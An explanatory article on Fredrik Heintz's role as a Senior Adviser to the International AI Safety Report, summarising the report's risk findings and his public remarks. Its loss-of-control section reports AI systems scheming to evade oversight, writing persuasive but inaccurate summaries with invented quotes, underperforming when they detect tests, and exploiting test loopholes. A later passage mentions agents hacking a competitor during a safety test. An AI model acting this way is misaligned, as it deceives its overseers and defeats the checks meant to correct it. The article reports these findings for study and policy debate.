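# Fredrik Heintz and the 2025 International AI Safety Report

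## What Heintz's position as Senior Adviser was

Fredrik Heintz is professor of computer science at Linköping University in Sweden. He was one of 32 Senior Advisers to the first International AI Safety Report, a review of research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. The UK government published the report on 29 January 2025, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, chaired it. Heintz received his doctorate from Linköping in 2009 and became full professor there in 2021, according to his university staff page, *Fredrik Heintz*. His main field is trustworthy AI, the European approach under which AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. He also works on autonomous systems and on stream reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from data as they arrive, and he coordinates TrustLLM, an EU project that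 trains large language models from scratch. He has held several Swedish and EU advisory posts, all separate from his role as Senior Adviser.

### How the report came about

The report goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a joint review of the science. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement dated 2 November, sets out the terms. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair the work. A group of leading AI academics would support him, and a panel of country representatives would advise. This distinction between academics and governments' nominees matters a good deal for Heintz's position. The review would summarise existing research instead of producing new findings, and it would make no policy recommendations.

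On 1 February 2024 the UK government renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety and announced the country panel. Its press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, also announced guiding principles modelled on bodies such as the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate science. The plan was for two versions. The shorter, interim version came out in May 2024 for the summit in Seoul. Writing on the full version ended on 5 December 2024, and it was published in late January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris.

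The 2023 statement was about "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) is about general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The report covers the most advanced of these systems at the time of writing, and future ones that might be more capable. It examines what they can do, what risks they pose, and what techniques exist to address those risks. It does not give a full account of the benefits or cover AI built for a single purpose. Heintz's work on language models is therefore within the report's subject, but much of his other research, such as route planning for drones, is largely outside it.

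### Who decided what

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of numbered principles and procedures, sets out the rules for both versions. These rules give the Chair ultimate responsibility for the report and the final decision on its scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, including the wording.

The Chair appoints the writing group, which drafts the text, and the senior experts who are to give the writers "direction, advice, and support". The rules contain little else about the work of a Senior Adviser. They do not set a number of meetings or a stage at which advisers must see a draft, and they do not require the writers to answer an adviser's comments. The "direction" cannot have been binding, because Bengio had the final say on every sentence.

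The Expert Advisory Panel is separate from the Senior Advisers. Governments nominate its members, one for each of 30 countries, and by January 2025 the UN, the EU and the OECD each had a nominee too. Panel members advise the Chair, while the Senior Advisers advise the writers. The rules also cover the Panel in much more detail. It must meet at least twice during the preparation of each report, with the Chair presiding, and its members receive a near-final version. The Chair and the Secretariat, the administrative staff at the UK's AI Safety Institute and at Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, try to bring the members to a consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides, and any member who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

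Unlike the Panel, Senior Advisers had no right under the rules to record an objection in the report. An adviser who thought a passage was wrong could try to persuade the writers or Bengio, or could say so elsewhere. It is hard to tell how much the Panel used its right. The interim report has a section headed "Differing views", but the January 2025 contents list does not. The rules also allowed objections in a footnote, so the missing section does not prove that everyone had come to agree.

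The rules require the UK government to publish the names of both writers and advisers, and both groups "assume shared credit as contributors". Bengio (2024) also groups them together in the foreword to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, where he thanks "my dedicated team of writers and senior advisers" separately from the Panel.

### Heintz on the contributor lists

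Heintz became a Senior Adviser between the interim report of May 2024, which lists 26 of them, and January 2025, when there were 32. In that time Paul Christiano, whose entry in the interim report already noted a move to the US AI Safety Institute, left and seven people joined. Besides Heintz, they were the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Clara Neppel of the engineers' association IEEE, and Bernhard Schölkopf of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany.

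The lists give names and affiliations but don't explain why these seven were chosen. Going by affiliation, the interim report had only one Senior Adviser at a research institution in the EU, Gaël Varoquaux of Inria in France. Heintz, Leavy and Schölkopf brought the number to four. The rules call for a breadth of views and, where relevant, a diversity of backgrounds, so Bengio may have been trying to fill a gap in European representation, though this is a guess based on the names.

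The dates also limit what Heintz can have influenced. If he joined after the interim report appeared, as the lists suggest, he had at most about seven months before writing ended. Most of the structure existed by then. The interim report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and under those headings it covers fake content, cyber offence, bias, loss of control, the labour market, privacy, copyright and other risks. The full report keeps this scheme with small changes of title. In his foreword of January 2025, Bengio describes the changes as more scientific rigour throughout, a discussion of open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), and a rearrangement for policymakers that puts more weight on gaps in the evidence. Any effect of Heintz's advice would be in that second round of work, which he shared with 31 other advisers and a larger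 writing group than before.

He was also the only contributor on the January 2025 list from a Swedish institution, but he did not represent Sweden, which had no seat on the Panel. Seats went to countries invited to the Bletchley Park summit, and Sweden is not listed among the countries that attended. TechSverige, the Swedish technology industry's trade association, complained of the absence in *Did Sweden skip the AI Summit?* (2023), then added in an update that Sweden may simply not have been invited. An invitation seems to have mattered more than attendance, since New Zealand has a nominee on the Panel but is missing from the UK government's list of countries at the summit. Sweden still had no nominee in July 2025, when the UK government last updated *International AI Safety Report*, its notice of Panel members. The closest Sweden had to an official representative was the EU's nominee,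 Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office, who represented the Union as a whole.

Brazil had both a Panel member and a Senior Adviser. André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, of the University of São Paulo, sat on the Panel at the request of the Brazilian science ministry. Bengio appointed Teresa Ludermir, of the Federal University of Pernambuco, as a Senior Adviser. Heintz was also a Senior Adviser appointed by Bengio, but his country had no one on the Panel.

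Bengio says in his foreword that 96 experts contributed to the report, while the abstract and the official web page, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, give the number as 100. The names listed add up to 96: the Chair, 33 Panel members, 30 people on the writing side and 32 Senior Advisers. The Senior Advisers, including Heintz, were therefore a third of the contributors.

### What can be attributed to him

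The 2025 report carries a disclaimer, on the page before the contents list, that its text does not represent the views of the Chair, of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any government that supported the work. Read literally, this covers even Bengio, who had final say over the wording, and it certainly covers Heintz. No sentence in the report can therefore be quoted as his opinion, and no passage carries an adviser's name that would make it an exception. The disclaimer is not evidence that he disagreed with anything either, so his views on each point remain unknown.

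One passage in the opening pages comes closer to a statement in which Heintz took part. There "the experts contributing to this report" write as "we", which includes Heintz as a listed contributor. They say that they still disagree on several questions, minor and major, about capabilities, risks and mitigations, but nevertheless consider the report essential for a common understanding. This amounts to support for the report, but readers cannot tell where Heintz stood on any particular disagreement.

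Bengio added the Chair's note at the front after 5 December 2024, when the AI company OpenAI had shared early test results for a model named o3. He writes in the first person about a result he had thought out of reach until recently. These are Bengio's views, and there is no reason to attribute them to the advisers.

Two other contributors have described how the work ran in practice. One of them, Carvalho, gave an account in Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025). Experts regularly reviewed drafts, and each had to suggest changes and additions. Later, two further committees took part: senior experts checked technical accuracy, and editors settled the final wording. A broader review for coherence and clarity came last. This is the most concrete description of the advisers' job from anyone involved, and it fits the rules,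 under which advisers checked the text and other people wrote it. But Carvalho sat on the Panel, so was describing the advisers from outside, and described them only as a group, without specifying how many comments any one adviser sent in or what they were about.

The other account comes from Princeton, which had people in both roles. In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Ali names three researchers. Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate in the writing group, led the section on open models. The section drew on a workshop at Princeton in September 2023, and Kapoor argued for judging such models by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what existing technology already makes possible. Ali ties Kapoor to a specific section but says only that the two Senior Advisers, Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten, contributed. Narayanan has written a book with Kapoor, so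 some of Narayanan's thinking may well have reached that section, but Ali does not claim this, even though the article was meant to publicise Princeton's part. Kapoor also told Ali that the experts held "wildly different opinions", which is another reason not to read the text as a statement of any one expert's beliefs.

None of this establishes what Heintz did. He may have commented on every chapter or on a few pages. The two accounts show what was normal for the group, and in both, other people wrote the text and an adviser's contribution can't be distinguished within it.

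Some institutions have credited Senior Advisers with writing the report. IFIP TC12's *The International AI Safety Report* (2025), a post by the AI committee of an international federation of computing societies, describes Ludermir as taking part in "writing this document", which is more than the rules support for a Senior Adviser. The Carnegie Endowment's page for the 2026 edition, Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, names two of its own people. Scott Singer was in that edition's writing group, but Munga was a Senior Adviser. Such bylines probably reflect the habit of citing every contributor as an author. A bibliography that lists Heintz as an author of the report follows the same habit and is not evidence that he drafted any of it. The CV on his staff page lists "Senior Advisor International AI Safety Report 2025, 2026" and does not mention authorship.

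### His later terms

The second year in that line refers to the next edition. Heintz stayed on after January 2025, first for two shorter publications between the full reports. Mila's *Cassidy MacNeil*, a profile of a member of Bengio's staff, includes his name in the author list for the first Key Update, on capabilities and risks. The second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, is dated 25 November 2025 in *Second key update* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 Senior Advisers for that update, including Heintz. He is also one of the 24 Senior Advisers in the second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 February 2026.

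By then, nine of the 32 advisers from January 2025 had left and one, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, had joined. Heintz and the six advisers who first appeared alongside him all remained, so everyone who left came from the earlier group.

The 2026 edition describes the advisers' task more plainly than the 2024 rules did. Outside specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the Panel, the Senior Advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society, and the writing team takes up their comments "where appropriate". By this description, an adviser is a reviewer whose suggestions the writers may decline. The process for the first edition, published in 2025, may have differed somewhat, but nothing in the 2024 rules gave advisers more power. The 2026 edition also had a narrower scope than the first. It covered "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities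 and left out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 report had included.

According to the January 2025 disclaimer, the report "does not represent" the views of any individual contributor. The disclaimers of November 2025 and February 2026 add the word "necessarily" before "represent". The newer wording is more natural, since a contributor may agree with the report, but it still doesn't show whether Heintz does.

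## What the report said about risk, uncertainty and missing evidence

The 2025 report keeps the interim report's three classes of risk from general-purpose AI. Malicious use is deliberate harm through fake content aimed at individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unintended harms, ranging from false medical advice and biased outputs to loss of control, in which AI systems would operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Systemic risks come more from how widely society uses the technology than from what a single model can do. The report lists these as job losses, the concentration of research in a few countries, dependence on a handful of companies, environmental damage, and privacy and copyright violations.

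The International AI Safety Report also separated established harms from emerging risks, and both groups included examples from different classes. Scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, biased or unreliable outputs and privacy violations were already well established. Evidence was still emerging for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control. Some experts thought these emerging risks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years.

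The 2025 International AI Safety Report classed a harm as "established" if it had happened, even if no one had counted the cases. Reports of harm from fake content were common, but there were no reliable statistics. Privacy violations were also classed as established, although researchers had found no evidence that they were widespread.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in managing emerging risks. AI capabilities sometimes improve in jumps, and risks can increase just as suddenly. Cheating in education with chatbots, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk arrives, the harder it is to manage by reacting, and the more valuable it is to prepare. But preparation has to start while the evidence is incomplete, when nobody can be sure whether the risk will materialise or already has. A government that acts at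 this point may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if it waits, it may be too late for any measure to work.

Companies and governments were developing two remedies. In one, a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears. In the other, the developer must provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because an inconclusive result delays release under the second remedy but triggers no safeguards under the first. Both remedies need good tests, which were scarce.

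In the second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the number of companies with a Frontier AI Safety Framework had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. These documents set out the tests and safeguards a developer intends to use as its models become more capable. It was often uncertain how well the safeguards prevented harm.

### The pace of progress

The other emerging risks depend heavily on how fast AI improves. According to the 2025 report, developers had been increasing the computing power ("compute") used to train the leading models about fourfold a year. That rate multiplies compute by 64 in three years and by 256 in four, so the report's projection of models trained with roughly 100 times the compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026 continues the existing trend. Extending the trend to 2030 gives about 10,000 times the 2023 level. The report described this as probably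 feasible, though data, chips, money or electricity could run short. Better training methods were also cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but that estimate was less certain.

It was much less clear what capabilities all this compute would produce. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a language model gets better at predicting the next word as its developers add compute and data, but these laws do not predict when a particular skill will appear. Some experts expected more scaling to overcome the remaining weaknesses, such as unreliability on long tasks, while others thought this would take new ideas. The International AI Safety Report concluded that the evidence was compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress, a range too wide to give policymakers much of a forecast. It also noted that there had been little study of the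 effect of using AI to speed up AI research.

The report was partly out of date before it appeared. In a Chair's note added late, Bengio reported that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and outperformed many human experts on some of them. The results suggested that developers could make further progress by letting a model use more compute on each problem, as well as by training larger models. Bengio took this as evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or even increase, and asked readers to bear it in mind when reading the risk assessments. There was no public information yet on how o3 handled open-ended real-world work.

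Later results supported the note on tests, but less so on realistic work. In the first Key Update, published in October 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that several models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, rose from under 5% for models of early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. But the best AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, completed only 30% of the tasks in a simulated small software firm, and the best model succeeded 12% of the time on open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip.

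In the second full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year, slightly faster than the earlier estimate. They also cite a measure of how long a software task AI agents can complete with 80% reliability. It had reached about half an hour, based on the time a human professional would need, and was doubling roughly every seven months. These better measurements of what AI could do had not narrowed the forecast of its progress. The report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and describes all four as plausible. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that six years' worth of recent progress would soon fit into two years, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%.

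### Cyber offence

In January 2025, AI systems could do hacking tasks of low and medium complexity. Researchers mostly measured this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker must find and exploit a weakness to reach protected data. According to Bengio and colleagues, models working without guidance could not solve exercises that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Teams of AI agents had found some previously unknown software flaws, though not very complicated ones. State-sponsored hackers were reportedly using general-purpose AI for supporting work such as translating technical papers and troubleshooting scripts.

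The main gap was in evidence from complete, realistic attacks. Capture-the-flag results can exaggerate a model's ability if its training data included the solutions. They can also understate the danger, because a near miss counts as a failure even when a person with moderate experience could finish the task. Researchers had done too little work on what attackers could achieve with AI.

It was also unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. The report said AI was likely to favour attackers only if it automated attacks but not the matching defences, or if attackers could get the best systems and some defenders could not. A hospital with old networks and little money for security could easily be in that position. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues set out the arguments on each side. An attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, while a defender has to fix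 them all. But most attacks take several steps, and each step gives the defender a chance to notice.

Evidence from 2025 showed stronger AI abilities in both cyberattack and cyberdefence. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the software flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. The Key Update describes the flaws as synthetic, meaning they were made for the test. The summary of the 2026 report leaves this out and refers to vulnerabilities in real software, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it was.

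By then there was also evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real operations. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. People still directed the operations, because AI systems lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. Some kinds of attack had become more frequent, but AI was only one possible cause, and better detection was another. The writers still could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Their evidence stops in December 2025, so the limits they describe may not apply to the AI systems of late 2026.

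### Biological and chemical attacks

Much of the new evidence on biological weapons in the 2025 report came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. In 72% of comparisons, evaluators rated o1's plans for reproducing known biological threats above plans by PhD experts. The model's plans also contained details that the evaluators could not find online. Earlier models had shown no significant advantage over the internet alone. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts with planning, and raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium".

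This evidence was about plans, but making a weapon also takes materials, expertise and skilled laboratory work. OpenAI had not assessed whether o1 was useful to novices, and nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with AI instructions. Experts therefore disagreed about how credible the danger from novices was. Some studies defined novices as members of the public, and others as people with a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject.

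More openness would not easily fix this, because governments classify much of the relevant research, including information about who might want such weapons and what obstacles they face. Treaties and the danger of accidents also limit the experiments researchers can do. Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 report that researchers often use harmless substitutes instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to judge how far the results apply to the dangerous versions.

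By 2026 there was stronger evidence about what AI models know. In one study, o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. There was also more evidence on "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with AI than with the internet alone. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, generally not statistically significant, but several were small and had used models that were soon out of date. A newer study found that AI without relevant safeguards helped substantially with tasks standing in for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts still disagreed about how much the practical obstacles would hold novices back.

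In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, although neither had definitive evidence that they would. Google DeepMind added protections after one of its models reached an early-warning level. Anthropic's and OpenAI's approach is close to requiring proof of safety, except that the companies still released the models and decided for themselves which protections were sufficient.

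### Loss of control

Experts agreed that the AI systems of January 2025 could not cause a loss of control. They disagreed about how likely it was in the next several years, more than they did about most other risks in the 2025 report. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it modestly likely but worth attention because the possible harm, up to human extinction, was so serious.

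The 2025 International AI Safety Report focuses on scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine human control. For this to happen, the systems would need capabilities such as carrying out long plans, deceiving people or copying themselves. They would also have to use these capabilities against human control, either because someone had told them to or because their training had gone wrong.

Tests of o1 had found rudimentary versions of several capabilities that AI could use to undermine human control. One research organisation reported that o1 could do simple "scheming", meaning achieving goals by evading human oversight. The report's writers thought AI was unlikely to become capable enough to undermine control within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case they could not rule it out. People therefore disagree about loss of control partly because they disagree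 about how fast AI will progress.

The evidence on how AI systems would use such capabilities was harder to interpret. Training can reward the wrong behaviour. In one experiment, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with made-up quotations. An AI system can also learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded one system for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old location.

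Some researchers also argue mathematically that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would have an incentive to escape oversight, because most goals are harder to achieve reliably if an overseer can interfere. Some of the main models behind this argument falsely assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely. They also rely on the idea of an AI system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly in a general-purpose model. The argument gives a reason for concern but doesn't estimate how likely a system is to escape oversight.

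The 2025 International AI Safety Report called for research into which combinations of capabilities would be enough to cause a loss of control, and whether these problems get easier or harder to fix as AI improves. It also called for more studies by independent evaluators, since companies have a financial interest in the results of their own tests. Researchers had paid particularly little attention to "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI and stop checking them.

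Much of the later evidence is about the tests themselves. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues describe a small number of studies in which models detected that they were being evaluated and gave misleading results, for example by underperforming. These were mostly laboratory studies, and other research found that the models were not yet capable enough for this to cause harm in real use. The 2026 report says that models had since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. It still judges that current AI systems could not cause a loss of control, but warns that tests before release might miss dangerous capabilities. This weakens both remedies for the evidence dilemma, because a misleading test can fail to trigger a safeguard or be taken as proof of safety.

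### Why the evidence was missing

Some of the gaps have technical causes, which Bengio and colleagues discuss in the report's chapter on challenges for risk management. People can use general-purpose AI for almost anything, so no laboratory can test every use. Developers train models instead of programming them step by step, and understand little about how the models work internally. Nobody can guarantee that a given system will never do a given thing. Testers can only try a sample of situations, and they miss problems. For example, users found ways around o1's safeguards within days of its release. Better methods should narrow these gaps.

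Other gaps exist because companies do not share information they have. They do much of the leading research, and they often treat training data, methods and operating procedures as commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators often need more time, more direct access to models and data, and more information about a company's own tests than they get, but companies typically have no strong incentive to provide these. Legal uncertainty over copyright has also led companies to disclose less about their training data, which makes outside safety research harder.

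Competition may add to the lack of evidence. A leading model is expensive to train but cheap to run. The report puts the cost of training GPT-4 at an estimated $40 million and the cost of answering a query at a few cents. In a market like this, the leading company can win a large share of customers, so it has a reason to cut testing short if that keeps it ahead. The report acknowledged that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking, and it relied on economic theory and on other industries, such as early commercial aviation.

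### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments that wait for strong evidence before regulating may not get it if companies hold part of it. They say the existing evidence is skewed towards risks that are easy to measure, have occurred before, or are ones companies choose to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

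Their proposal distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but not process rules, because those produce evidence. They list 15 measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined in February 2025 fully required independent risk assessments.

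One of Casper and colleagues' main targets is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. They also object that five of the 17 authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. That objection is fair, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong. Casper and Bommasani were both in the 2025 report's writing group, and five of Bommasani's co-authors were Senior Advisers to the report. Heintz was not an author of either paper.

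Bommasani and colleagues want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, not for every kind of rule, and the same article calls for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues find these proposals too vague because they give regulators no particular role. Both groups want more information and see a case for caution about heavy restrictions, so they disagree mainly about how soon governments should require disclosure.

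Casper and colleagues have the better case on that question, but they underestimate the difficulty of specifying which models a reporting rule should cover. They accept that training compute and cost can be poor proxies for risk, but defend thresholds based on them because the only harm they expect is some unnecessary paperwork. A threshold can also miss models that it ought to cover. According to the 2026 report, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. A compute threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker model. Governments could still require reports, but they would need to revise the thresholds often, or add other criteria, to keep covering the most capable models.

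## What Heintz has said in public about AI risk and regulation

Heintz is not known to have commented publicly on the 2025 report or its 2026 successor. *News & Publications*, his Reasoning and Learning Lab's list of its media coverage up to July 2026, has no entry about either report. His public statements on AI go back to before he became an adviser and cover some of the same questions as the report.

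The list is useful mainly for dates. It gives only a line or two per item, and some articles filed under Heintz's name are mostly about other people. For example, a June 2025 article in the business daily Dagens industri has a headline calling new rules a threat, but that warning appears to come from Anna Felländer, the founder of an AI company, not from Heintz.

### Trustworthy AI and the knowledge behind rules

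In September 2022, Linköping University was coordinating TAILOR, an EU network of research centres that had just produced a roadmap towards trustworthy AI for funders and decision-makers. "Legislation and standards must be based on knowledge," Heintz told Linköping University (2022), adding that researchers could provide that knowledge by explaining where the science stood. In context, he was arguing that experts should have a say in the rules, which is compatible with regulating early, though the quote alone could be read as a demand that governments wait for strong evidence. He said this two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he was probably not thinking of the systems that the 2025 report covers.

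Much of Heintz's recent research on trustworthy AI is about fairness. With Md Fahim Sikder and others, he has published FairX, a tool for comparing models on fairness, usefulness and explainability, and methods for generating synthetic data that is less biased than the original data. The 2025 report classed biased outputs as an established harm. Researchers can measure this bias in existing systems much more easily than they can measure loss of control, so these papers are little evidence of what Heintz thinks about the emerging risks.

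His other line of work combines machine learning, which finds patterns in data, with machine reasoning, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. A person can read and check an explicit rule, unlike most of what a neural network has learned.

### Europe, regulation and jobs in 2025

In March 2025, Heintz told Akavia Aspekt, a Swedish trade union magazine, that the EU ought to build a "CERN for AI", referring to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund jointly. In April he told another magazine, Arbetarskydd, that it was important for Europe to build its own technology. He was already working on this through TrustLLM, which the university has described as an attempt to build a reliable, open and sustainable ChatGPT for European languages.

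The 2025 report listed the concentration of AI research in a few countries and society's dependence on a few companies as systemic risks. A joint European laboratory might reduce both, but people can also support one for economic reasons. Heintz has cited competition with the US and China when explaining why Europe should hurry.

In October 2025 Heintz told Östgöta Correspondenten, a Linköping newspaper, that he expected AI to change occupations more than eliminate them. This view is relatively optimistic, but it doesn't contradict the 2025 report, which treated large-scale job losses as a risk for which evidence was still emerging.

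Heintz explained artificial general intelligence on Swedish Radio in June and discussed AI regulation there in August with Carolina Brånby, a lawyer at the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise. The Reasoning and Learning Lab notes that both broadcasts took place, but not how he defined artificial general intelligence or which rules he defended or criticised.

### The "four global risks" article

According to the headline of a February 2026 article in a supplement to the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten, a professor sees four global risks as the biggest threats. Given that headline and the release of the second International AI Safety Report on 3 February, the article at first looks like the missing comment on the safety report. The Reasoning and Learning Lab quotes a line from the article saying that Heintz "led parts of the work", but the line does not name the work.

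This is unlikely to mean the safety report, whose Senior Advisers advised the writers and did not lead any part of it. The AI Commission, which advised the Swedish government, is a better guess, although its report was more than a year old by then. The university had used almost the same words about his role in the Commission in November 2024. He may also have led parts of some other project. The list also has half a sentence in which Heintz doubts something about political control and regulation, but it breaks off before it is clear what he doubts, so it is not evidence that he is for or against regulation.

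### Cybercrime, extinction and outside scrutiny

In July 2026 Heintz was among the experts in a Svenska Dagbladet article on cybercrime, under a headline saying that sharper AI was expected to increase attacks. He also directs RESIST, a national research centre with SEK 60 million in funding that works on protecting AI systems themselves from cyberattacks and manipulation. The 2025 report's chapter on cyber offence was mostly about a different problem, criminals and states using AI to attack other people's computers. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud could face both problems, since an attacker might use AI to break into its network or might trick the fraud detector.

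Heintz made his clearest statement on extreme risk in a September 2026 interview with Aktuellt, the evening news programme of the Swedish broadcaster SVT. AI agents had hacked a competitor's systems during a safety test, and OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown in AI development. According to *Svensk professor om AI-risken* (Söderlund, 2026), Heintz considered the risk "low" but not possible to "exclude". He was not afraid that AI would wipe out humanity, but he saw reason to worry about how unpredictable some models were.

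Söderlund presents this as the opposite of what several American AI executives think. They disagree less than this suggests, because the executives were talking about what to do, while Heintz was talking about how likely a disaster was. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% might call it low and still want a slowdown, given what is at stake. Heintz gave no figure or time frame, so it is hard to say how much he disagrees with the executives even about the probability.

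Heintz is just as hard to place among the experts in the 2025 report. Some of them considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. Heintz was talking about extinction, which is only the worst outcome of a loss of control. His answer seems to rule out the view that extinction is likely, but it fits either of the others. He also gave it 20 months after the report appeared, when AI systems were much more capable, so it doesn't show what he thought while he was advising the writers.

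Heintz was more specific about missing evidence. He told Aktuellt that "we have very little insight" into AI systems and that few third parties evaluate them. He said more outside evaluation would increase transparency and understanding. On this point he comes closest to the 2025 report, in which Bengio and colleagues found that independent evaluators often lacked the time, access and information they needed. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in their paper on evidence-based policy, want governments to require independent risk assessments by law. Heintz's remark supports independent assessment, but he could have had voluntary access in mind rather than a legal requirement.

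### AI that does not know when it is wrong

On 2 December 2026 the Swedish Research Council and the innovation agency Vinnova announced SEK 425 million over five years for the Robotics Institute of Sweden, which Heintz will lead. He gives his most direct account of what makes AI untrustworthy in Linköping University's *LiU leads cluster of excellence in robotics and AI* (2026). He says robots can learn new tasks and adapt to new places but are not yet reliable "because they don't know when they're wrong". The problem is greatest where there is little data to learn from. His institute is to build robots that notice when something is about to go wrong and recover, and will test them in places such as underground mines, dense forests and active construction sites.

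This is a malfunction problem, in the 2025 report's terms, and it doesn't require an AI system to have bad goals. The video-game system that ran to where the coin used to be had the same weakness, since nothing in its training signalled that it had made a mistake. Much of the institute's work will fall outside the report's subject, because a robot built for one job in a mine is not general-purpose AI. But the question of whether a trained system can detect its own errors applies to both such robots and general-purpose AI.

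Heintz also says that the EU and Sweden "can't afford to delay" the move to robots, given the speed of AI development and the scale of American and Chinese spending. He considers robots necessary in healthcare and in industries short of workers, such as forestry and mining. This is not an answer to the September calls for a slowdown, which were about the most advanced AI models. He was also speaking as the head of an institute that had just received a large grant, which gave him a reason to argue against delay. In the same interview he asks for help in telling the real technological shift from the hype.

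Heintz wants the institute to study who is responsible when a robot causes harm and how to apply rules such as the EU's AI Act in practice. He takes the Act as given and treats applying it as a research problem to work on alongside the technology.

### Three collective documents

Heintz has also contributed to three documents that many people jointly wrote or approved. They differ so much in purpose that none is a good guide to his own opinions, but together they show the kinds of advice he has been willing to put his name to.

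The first is the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Hyperight, a Swedish media company, lists Heintz as a member of the group. He summarises the guidelines in a set of lecture slides, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Heintz, 2024). The guidelines mainly address what would make AI deserve people's trust, and they treat AI as a means and not an end. They base the ethical side of trustworthy AI on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and what it is for. They turn these principles into requirements, and the requirements into a list of questions for assessing a system.

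A developer can work through such a list without first deciding how likely a disaster is, which helps when nobody knows the probabilities. But the list works best when the developer knows what the system is for. A hospital can ask whether a program for reading X-rays is fair to all its patients, but the 2025 report pointed out that the maker of a chatbot cannot foresee every use.

The second document is the Swedish AI Commission's final report, which the Commission delivered to the government on 26 November 2024, halfway through its allotted time. Heintz was a member of the Commission and led parts of the work. The university reported in its headline that day that the Commission wanted Sweden to invest in AI. The report was policy advice to a government, whereas the ethics guidelines are aimed mainly at people who build and use AI.

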